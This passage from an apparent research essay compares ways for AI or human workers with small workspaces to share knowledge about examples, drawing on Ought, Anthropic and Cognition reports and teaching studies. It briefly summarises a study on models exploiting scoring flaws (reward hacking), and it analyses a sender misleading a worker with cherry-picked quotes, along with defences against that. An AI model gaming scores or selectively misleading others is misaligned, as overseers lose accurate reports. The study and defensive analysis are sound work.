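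Arithmetic meets this condition, but the magazine problem may not. Suppose a helper sees the freelance writer's draft and the question "Does this suit the magazine?", but none of the accepted articles. Her answer can't depend on which thirty articles the others have read, so if two editors would disagree about the draft, she will be wrong about one of them. She needs the articles outside her workspace as evidence, and hiding them can only make her answer less accurate.

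A way of dividing work that suits one task may hurt performance on another that looks similar. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested for this in a model with extra training as a recursive language model. In one task, the model had to count the emails with a certain property, which it could do by splitting the emails into batches, counting each batch and adding up the results. In the other, it had to count the different people who had sent the emails. If Alice and Bob wrote the emails in the first batch, and Alice, Bob and Carol wrote those in the second, adding the batch counts gives five instead of three. Hurley predicted that the extra training would make the model add up the counts in both tasks.

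Each model did 13 matched pairs of tasks twice, with only the random seed changed. Hurley compared how much training changed accuracy on each task. In the first run, the change on the sender task was 7.7 percentage points worse than the change on the email task. In the second, it was 46.2 points worse, which by itself would have passed every numerical test Hurley had set in advance. But most of the second gap came from the trained model getting better at counting emails. Each model double-counted senders in two of 13 cases in the first run and one of 13 in the second. Hurley concluded that the study neither shows the predicted harm nor rules it out, partly because nobody had checked whether the two tasks looked alike to the root.

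A mistake in preparing the tasks left the boundaries between emails unclear, so the trained model split 14 emails into 181 paragraphs and counted 46 senders instead of three. As with Ought's book, how a text is stored can determine what each worker sees.

### What builders of agent systems report

Companies that sell AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps without supervision) have also described how their agents share information. These accounts draw on daily use in real tasks, but they rarely include controlled comparisons or enough data for others to check the claims.

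*Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length from Anthropic's June 2025 description of its research system. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead has to give each subagent an objective, an answer format and clear limits on the task. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2%. In one example, subagents found all the board members of the technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent, searching step by step, failed. However, a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent, so the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

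Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. That is roughly 750 to 1,500 words, or 10 to 20 times what fits into Ought's 400 characters. Even so, it warns that summarizing too aggressively can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". In the same way, the reader of the article about the flooded town lost the character who never returns.

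Anthropic also describes agents that keep file paths, web links and stored searches, and open them when needed. A file's name, folder, size and date give a model some idea of whether to open it, whereas Ought's pointer labels, such as #1, reveal nothing about the content, which is why Patchwork could reuse actions so widely. A file name such as "rejected, too confessional" is already a very short summary, and it can mislead in the same ways as a longer one.

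Repeated summarizing loses more detail than a single summary. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. A reference avoids this because the tenth worker can open the same text as the first. *Context Engineering*, a set of notes on agent design, lists "subagent output to filesystem" among the features of Anthropic's research system. When a subagent's findings are in a file, the lead agent can pass on the file's name instead of describing the findings again.

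Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares repeated handoffs to the game of telephone. Its engineers once gave planning, programming, testing and reviewing to separate agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work. They now recommend dividing a task according to what each worker needs to know. An agent that looks up a customer's order can read 2,000 tokens of history and return 50 to 100, because it is clear beforehand that the status and date matter. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the background. By the same reasoning, whoever has read the thirty articles should judge the draft.

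Anthropic found that checking works well as a separate job because the checker can test a program without knowing how it was written. Relay's players benefited from tests for the same reason. Checking usually fails because the agent stops after one or two tests pass.

Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argues against dividing work among agents at all in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). He imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird from a different game. Both follow their instructions, but each also makes choices about style that it doesn't report. Yan wants every agent to see the full record of what the others have read, asked and done, and prefers that agents work one after another.

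A full record soon outgrows the context window, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what later steps would need. Yan warned that this takes a lot of work. He also thought planning could partly help, because an agent that commits to a structure early has less to summarize again later. In his view, working well with others requires a good idea of what they know, and the models of the time were bad at this.

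In April 2026, Cognition revised its position in Yan's article "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working" (Cognition, 2026). It now finds that a narrower class of multi-agent systems works, in which several agents contribute ideas but changes to the program still happen one at a time. This keeps the hidden choices about style in one place. ZenML's *Multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* adds that Cognition still finds it hard to train models to delegate and communicate with one another.

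### Returning to a reader who remembers

Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a large task among other agents. Each of these agents has a link that lets a user inspect its work or send it a message. The links resemble Ought's agent pointers, which didn't work properly with people because the person replacing the first worker had only that worker's notes.

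A language model's state depends on the text in its context window. If the system saves that text, it can restore the reader of the flood article exactly as it was, ask whether the draft reminds it of anything, and then ask an identical copy something else. It could repeat this for all thirty readers after every new finding. At about 2,700 tokens per article, 6,000 such checks would require processing about 16 million tokens. This largely answers the objection that workers can't be consulted after they report, though it still misses patterns that appear only across several articles.

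Instances of the same model also share their training, so they have far more common background than thirty strangers do. If one instance describes a draft as "like early Hemingway, but apologetic", the next will connect those words with much the same texts. A short message can then evoke a whole style that the sender couldn't have described in 400 characters, but only if the style already has a name or a famous example. The preferences of one magazine editor probably have neither, and a comparison with Hemingway may suggest features that the editor dislikes. The instances also share blind spots, so if one misses the irony in a review, asking five more may not help. None of these studies measured how much of a style a short comparison conveys.

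Model workers could also pass each other numbers instead of words. As a model reads, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, which a copy of the same model could use directly. The worker that read an article would then not have to put its impression into a sentence. Passing the numbers on would save time, but the copy could get the same information by reading the article, since the same model computes the same numbers from the same text. The numbers also take up as much of the context window as the article would. Compressing them would save space but could lose details, just as a summary can. A person can compare a summary with the article and notice what is missing, but can't read a list of numbers, so passing numbers would give up the readable record that Stuhlmüller had wanted.

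## Message designs for carrying examples, compared

Workers have to write to each other in words if people are to check their messages, and somebody has to choose those words. An invented case, with illustrative figures, makes the options easier to compare. A newspaper editor has marked 30 film reviews, half as favourable and half as unfavourable, and a worker must judge a new review by the same standard. The standard isn't obvious, because the editor has marked some reviews as favourable although the critic grumbles throughout, and others as unfavourable although the critic recommends the film. Each review has 5,000 characters, and a workspace shows 400 at a time, not counting the question.

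Reading one review takes 13 windows of 400 characters, so reading all 30 takes 390. A 150-character summary is 3% as long as the review. If the last worker wants to see something from all 30 reviews on one screen, each review gets 13 characters, the length of "sad, but warm".

The sender may be an expert who has read all 30 reviews, as in factored evaluation. In factored generation, no worker reads a whole review. For each review, thirteen workers each read one window and write a 30-character note, such as "mocks plot, likes the actress", and a fourteenth turns the 390 characters of notes into a 150-character summary. The 30 reviews take 420 workspaces, and the workers who write the summaries see none of the critics' words.

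| Design | What the last worker receives | Characters | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | One rule | Up to 200 | Experiments with drawings |
| Summaries | 30 summaries of 150 | 4,500 | Everyday practice |
| Selected quotes | 30 quotes of 200 | 6,000 | Ought's film-review experiment, for claims about one review |
| Labelled pointers | 30 labels of 13 and one whole review | 5,390 | Everyday practice among AI agents |
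| Contrasting pairs | Five pairs of 400 | 2,000 | Experiments with short strings; a proposal for reviews |
| Similarity query | 30 replies of 13 | 390 | Proposal |
| Test | Ten excerpts of 200 | 2,000 | Informal use in Relay |
| Refined hypothesis | One rule | Up to 200 | Proposal, with one related experiment |

### One rule or thirty summaries

An expert might send the rule "Favourable if the critic is glad he saw the film, whatever he thinks of the plot." This takes one message of about 80 characters, so the last worker has plenty of room for the new review. However, the rule omits the exceptions and doesn't specify how glad the critic has to be.

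People can pass on much of what they learn from examples by stating rules. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), a teacher clicked through 50 drawings of flowers, fish or other living things to learn which belonged to an invented species. The teacher then described the species to a student in an online chat, and both sorted 50 new drawings. Students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, and the conversations took 57 seconds less on average than studying the drawings. Teachers mostly wrote general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", and seldom described individual drawings.

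However, every species in this experiment followed a definite rule, such as having purple petals or thorns. The students could also ask questions, and they and their teachers exchanged more follow-up messages (1,751) than unprompted explanations (1,012). A worker who receives one short message and can't reply might do considerably worse.

Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student's answers differed from her own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 drawings, and from those of another student's teacher for the same species on 13.5. In a tree, one expert's misreading of the editor would reach everyone who received the rule. Some teachers also failed to find the obvious word. One described bugs without wings as "like a worm". The journal version of *Show or Tell?* confirms that explanations are much less effective when the teacher can't refer to the features that matter.

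Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues compared teaching categories with words and teaching them with examples. According to *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, the two worked equally well when teachers could produce as much material as they wanted, and combining them worked best. When teachers were limited to ten words or two pictures of fish, words were more reliable, and students mostly either understood the rule or guessed. There was some sign that pictures failed more often when the fish also varied in irrelevant ways. Film reviews vary in many irrelevant ways, so a worker who receives two without comment has little chance of guessing what the editor noticed.

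Moskvichev and colleagues chose categories that people can put into words because they expected verbal teaching of other categories to fail. Their results are good evidence for sending a rule when there is one, but they don't show what to do about example-based knowledge that nobody can state. An earlier model from the same line of work, in *A picture is worth 717 words*, assumes that words are best for drawing the rough boundaries of a category and examples for adjusting them. For the reviews, this would mean using half of the workspace for the rule and half for a passage that barely counts as favourable.

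Thirty summaries keep the cases separate, so a later worker can still discover that the rule has exceptions. But only two fit in a workspace with room for the new review, so the worker needs 15 workspaces to see them all, and comparing summaries across workspaces requires further notes. If the readers agree beforehand on what to report, the summaries are easier to compare, but they will probably omit any feature that isn't on the list.

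### Quotes and labelled pointers

A 200-character quote holds slightly more than the summary, in the critic's own words. In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) found that showing people which part of an example matters helps them learn. Their system taught people to recognize difficult categories of images. When it highlighted the parts of each image responsible for the label, people did better on new images, on average, than when it gave only the label.

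A quote is like such a highlight, but without the rest of the picture. The equivalent of a highlighted picture would be the full review with two sentences underlined, which doesn't fit in the workspace. A compromise is to attach a pointer to each quote so that the worker can open the window it came from and the windows on either side, and read up to 1,200 characters around a suspicious phrase. This would probably have prevented some errors in Ought's film-review experiment, though not those where the context was spread over the whole review.

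Pointers with descriptive labels let the worker choose what to read. She could see 30 labels of 13 characters at once, but a small hierarchy allows longer labels. If someone sorts the reviews into five groups of six, each group label can be 80 characters long and each review label 66. She reads one window of group labels, one window of review labels, and the 13 windows of the review she chooses. That makes 15 windows, compared with 390 for reading every review.

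The person judging a new review can read the chosen example in full, but she has to choose it by its label. A label such as "cruel about the script, still marked favourable" helps if the new review is also cruel about its film's script. If the new review is puzzling because the critic seems to pity the actors, and no label mentions pity, she has no reason to open one example before another. Builders of AI agents use file names in this way every day, but they have published little evidence of how often the names lead an agent to the wrong file.

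### Pairs that differ in one respect

Suppose the editor would mark a review as favourable if it ended "The plot makes no sense, and I didn't care", but as unfavourable if it ended "The plot makes no sense, and I stopped caring". The two sentences total fewer than 100 characters, and they show that the critic's interest in the film determines the editor's label even when the critic complains about the plot. The pair points to the relevant difference without naming it, which makes it attractive for knowledge that the sender can't easily put into words.

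People seem to choose such pairs naturally when they teach. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), teachers had to convey rules about strings of characters through examples that followed or broke them. For a rule about American zip codes, a teacher might give 12345 as correct and then 1234 as incorrect. For a rule about brackets, they gave strings that lacked only the closing bracket. Many incorrect examples looked like lightly edited versions of correct ones. The examples helped other people who saw them, and the researchers concluded that a handful of well-chosen examples can be good evidence even for a complex rule.

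The 30 reviews don't come in such pairs. A favourable review can be combined with an unfavourable one in 225 ways, but the two will nearly always differ in film, jokes and much else. So the sender has to change a passage and then know how the editor would mark the new version. An expert may be able to predict this, but a tree of workers would have to ask the editor, who may not be available.

Even with the editor's help, pairs work poorly when an effect comes from many details together. If a critic's affection for a film shows in ten small remarks, removing one will probably leave the verdict unchanged, and someone who saw ten such pairs could conclude that none of the remarks matters. The sender would have to remove several at once, and the pair might then be too long for the workspace. For reviews, contrasting pairs are therefore a proposal with some support from much simpler material.

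### Asking which example is most similar

The readers of the 30 reviews could also keep their workspaces open, through agent pointers, and wait for a question. When the new review arrives, the last worker sends each of them a 400-character extract or description and asks how much it resembles their review. This takes 30 messages and 30 short replies. To show every reader the whole new review, she has to send each of them 13 windows. That takes 390 messages, as many as it takes to read all the examples once.

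Seeing the new review, a reader can remember something she left out of her notes, such as a critic's pity for an actor. The last worker can ask for any resemblances and look at the labels of the most similar reviews, without needing to know that pity matters.

Resemblance may be misleading, however. Two reviews of films by the same director can share names, scenes and complaints and still have opposite labels. Asking for the most similar favourable review and the most similar unfavourable one, and then asking what separates them, would help. In Ought's 2018 design paper, a worker could tell one agent to have two others debate a question and return a list of their arguments. That would suit this case, with the readers of the closest reviews on each side as the debaters. The last worker would see their best arguments, but she would still have to judge which resemblance the editor would care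 about.

Only language models get the full benefit, because a person's replacement has only the first reader's notes. The similarity query is still a proposal. Its usefulness depends on whether readers notice the right resemblances, and no experiment described so far has measured this.

### A test of whether the message worked

A sender usually can't see what the recipient has misunderstood, but she can include a test, as some Relay players did with their programs. For example, she could set aside ten of the 30 reviews and send an excerpt from each without its label. The last worker would mark the excerpts as favourable or unfavourable, and a helper would compare the worker's answers with the editor's.

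Someone who guesses will get at least eight of the ten right 5.5% of the time. Someone whose real accuracy is 80% will reach eight only 68% of the time, so the test would fail about a third of fairly good recipients. A longer test would be more reliable but would leave fewer reviews to learn from. Excerpts are also a poor test if the verdict depends on the whole text, and reading ten complete reviews takes 130 windows.

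A test doesn't explain the editor's standard, and a worker who fails may not know why. It is still useful alongside other designs because it can reveal that a rule everyone thought was clear doesn't work. But it measures only one person's understanding, so if a new worker takes over the workspace, the note "passed, 9 out of 10" is no evidence that she reads the rule the same way, and she would have to take the test herself.

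### A written hypothesis refined against every example

The designs so far assume that someone already knows the standard or that the last worker can find it in what she receives. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) describes a way to search for the standard. The idea comes from Christiano, and Barnes worked on this simplified version with him at OpenAI.

Barnes uses photographs of dogs. Suppose all the huskies in a labelled collection are on snow, but some of those in a new collection are on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the lower half of the picture mean "husky", because this fits the labelled photographs perfectly. Most people would find it much more plausible that "husky" means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. So the system searches for written instructions that people find plausible and that lead them to the right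 labels. People then use the best instructions on the new photographs.

Let z be the instructions, x an example and y its correct label. The system looks for the z with the highest score:

```
score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)
```

P(z) is the probability a person assigns to the instructions before seeing the labels. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person relying on the instructions would assign to the correct label of one example. The sum is over all the examples. Because people are bad at stating such probabilities, Barnes suggests asking them to compare two hypotheses or two labels instead. Models then learn to predict their answers, so people don't have to make every judgment themselves.

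For the reviews, hypothesis A might be that favourable reviews recommend the film, and hypothesis B that favourable reviews show the critic was glad to have seen it. If a person using A gives the editor's actual label a probability of 70% for each of the 30 reviews, and a person using B gives it 80%, the labels favour B by a factor of (0.8 / 0.7)^30, or about 55. B then ends up more plausible than A unless people initially considered it more than 55 times less plausible. The difference would be hard to notice in only two or three reviews.

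People's sense of what is plausible also helps the search avoid rules that fit the labels by coincidence. If workers try 1,000 rules that have nothing to do with the editor's standard, such as whether the review has an even number of commas, there is about an even chance that at least one will match 24 or more of the 30 labels. A person would give the comma rule a very low P(z), so it would need far better evidence than 24 matches to be chosen.

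This design is especially suitable for factored cognition because each judgment involves only the hypothesis and one example. Adding up the judgments combines the evidence, so nobody has to remember 30 reviews, and workers can use a pattern that none of them has seen as a whole. Someone still has to propose the right hypothesis, and Barnes considers searching through long texts difficult, partly because nothing indicates which small change of wording would improve the score. One remedy is to train a model to imitate how people suggest hypotheses.

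The method still requires reading each review in pieces. If the hypothesis takes up 200 characters of the workspace, 200 remain for the review, which needs 25 windows. Checking one hypothesis against all 30 reviews takes 750 windows, and checking 100 hypotheses takes 75,000. Models could do this work, but each would see only a fragment of a review, and the review's warmth may depend on the whole text.

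Barnes calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and doubts that text can convey every kind of knowledge efficiently. Explaining dog breeds in words is probably much harder than showing pictures of them, so the instructions might need diagrams. The message could also include a neural network with notes about what its parts detect. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling photographs, who would need written instructions for calculating edges from pixels but could manage the task with detectors for floppy ears and tails. A worker could likewise use a detector for warmth in reviews without reading the reviews, but she would have to trust that it detects warmth and not, say, the names of popular actors. Similarly, the notes on the dog network must not present a detector for snow as a detector for huskies.

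A related paper, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026), gives some idea of how much written instructions can hold. To find out in plain English how models exploit flaws in scoring, the researchers had one language model repeatedly rewrite another's instructions to raise the second model's score on a task. In two of three tasks, no set of instructions scored as high as ordinary training, which changes the model's internal weights. The researchers note that some strategies may be hard to express in words, but the search may also have missed better instructions. Part of the gap closed when the rewriting model could see examples of a trained model's work, so at least some of what was missing could be written down.

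Their instructions also tended to leave out whatever the receiving model did anyway. In an early version of a word game, the model was supposed to criticize its own answers but often didn't, even before anyone had optimized the instructions. The final instructions therefore didn't need to include hiding mistakes. Similarly, a hypothesis that works for one group of workers may omit something another group needs to be told.

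Tessler and colleagues studied people who played video games and passed advice along a chain, and found some evidence that gradual refinement works. Certain kinds of knowledge in the messages were associated with success, even after accounting for how much the messages contained. They also thought that passing on and revising a message helped knowledge accumulate, but couldn't guarantee the same result for single messages written from scratch.

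### Who should choose what crosses

Either the sender has to know which details to include, or the recipient has to know which to ask about. Suppose a reader might notice 50 things about a review, and five of them affect the editor's verdict. An expert who knows the five can describe them in 200 characters, or 40 each. A recipient who doesn't know them may have to ask about all 50. But a worker who has read only one example doesn't know them either, and if she reports five things at random, she has a 10% chance of mentioning any particular one.

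Selection is therefore much more efficient when the sender is an expert, but exploration is safer otherwise. The similarity query splits the choice of examples between the recipient, who describes the new review, and the readers, who decide which of their memories it brings up. A conversation also splits the choice, but each reply uses another message.

A sender could also use reflection, Ought's device for examining the tree of workspaces, to find out what the recipient needs. In Ought's example, a worker about to report an area uses it to learn that square metres would be the most useful unit. A reader of one of the 30 reviews could learn that the new review pities its actors, and then look for pity in the review she has. This makes her message more relevant, but the hint of what somebody hopes to find may also influence how she reads.

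Choosing examples well helps, though not always by much. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), 60 people tried to learn ten concepts, each with two typical numbers, from two examples per concept. People given examples by a trained computer teacher were right 18% of the time, compared with 8% for people given random examples. Both groups did badly, perhaps because they expected a different kind of concept. A recipient who doesn't know what kind of standard the editor might have could likewise misread even the best-chosen pair of reviews.

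Helpful senders may also choose examples that are too easy. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* describes a game in which people made necklaces to teach a learner certain bead patterns. Their necklaces were simpler than necklaces picked at random from all the suitable ones. Simplicity makes a pattern easier to see, but a worker who has received only clear reviews will have little idea how to handle a grudging one.

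### When the sender wants to mislead

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) studied how learners can benefit when a teacher chooses examples for a purpose. A learner who assumes the examples were chosen to help her can conclude more from two of them than from two random ones. The same assumption makes her easy to mislead if the sender wants a particular answer.

Suppose 12 of the 30 reviews complain about the plot, and the editor marked six of those as favourable and six as unfavourable, so the complaint doesn't help predict the verdict. The new review also complains about the plot, and the sender wants the last worker to reject it. He sends her four quotes complaining about the plot, all from reviews the editor marked as unfavourable. Each quote is genuine and each label is correct, but she will probably conclude that the editor dislikes reviews with this complaint.

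If the software picked four of the 12 reviews at random instead, all four would be unfavourable only 3% of the time. Random sampling is a good check on this kind of bias because the sender has no influence over it. But small random samples often miss rare features. If only three of the 30 reviews show pity for the actors, a random sample of four will miss all three 64% of the time. A sensible compromise would be to have the sender choose two examples and the software pick two at random, and to show the worker which are which.

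The software would also have to choose the passages, because a biased sender can take a random review and quote its one negative sentence. A random window avoids this, but if only one of the 13 windows contains the decisive sentence, the worker will usually miss it. So random passages are better for estimating what is typical of a review than for finding a decisive sentence.

An opponent can find that sentence. One favourable review that calls the plot senseless refutes the rule that reviews with this complaint are always unfavourable. If the sender claims only that they are usually unfavourable, the opponent needs a count. If rebuttals could be claims, she could write "six of the 12 are favourable", and 12 helpers could check it, one for each review. This works because a complaint about the plot is easier to recognize than a bored tone.

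### An experiment that would compare the designs

In a proposed experiment, a real editor would mark reviews by her own standard, and participants would judge new reviews by that standard after receiving one of the eight kinds of message. A full-access group would read all 30 examples before judging. Another group would receive no message and rely on common sense. This comparison matters because anyone can tell that most glowing reviews are favourable, so the new reviews should include many on which common sense and the editor disagree.

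The result for each design would be the share of the accuracy gap it closes between people with no message and people with full access. If people with no message are right 60% of the time, people with full access 90%, and people with a rule 75%, the rule closes half the gap. At first, everyone should be able to read the new review in full. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that the message about the examples failed or that the judge saw too little of the review. A later version could limit the new review to 400 characters per workspace as well.

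Every design should have the same limit on total characters, for instance 2,000 split into five windows of 400. Moskvichev and colleagues had to set separate limits for words and pictures, but reviews are all text, so a single limit works. Senders with a short rule could use the remaining space for exceptions or borderline cases. The researchers should separately record how much everyone read to produce the message, since a refined hypothesis may be short only because thousands of earlier judgments went into it.

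Each recipient should work with only one design and should not have seen the reviews before, so that she can't use earlier knowledge in place of the message. Each design also needs many senders. Chopra and colleagues found that students resemble their own teachers, so testing one sender's rule on 100 recipients would measure that sender's skill more than how well rules work in general. To reliably detect a difference between 75% and 85% accuracy, the experiment would need about 250 independent judgments per group. Eight designs and two comparison groups would bring the total to about 2,500, slightly fewer than Ought collected for its film-review experiment. Judgments that depend on the same sender aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

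Ought has published all its argument trees, judgments and written explanations from that experiment. They cover 51 reviews, enough for a trial run with 30 examples and 21 new cases, though an editor would still have to mark them. Language models could also take part, and a fresh instance would have no memory of earlier rounds. That would require new reviews, because Ebert's may be in the models' training data.

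The experiment should include two kinds of standard, one of them easy to state, such as ignoring complaints about the plot. For the other, people who have read all 30 reviews should agree with the editor's verdicts but be unable to write a rule that lets others reproduce them. Half of the senders could also have a reason to mislead, with and without random examples as a check. The researchers should decide on the analysis before they see any results. If a design closes most of the gap for the standard that nobody can state, it would be the first good evidence that short messages can carry such knowledge.
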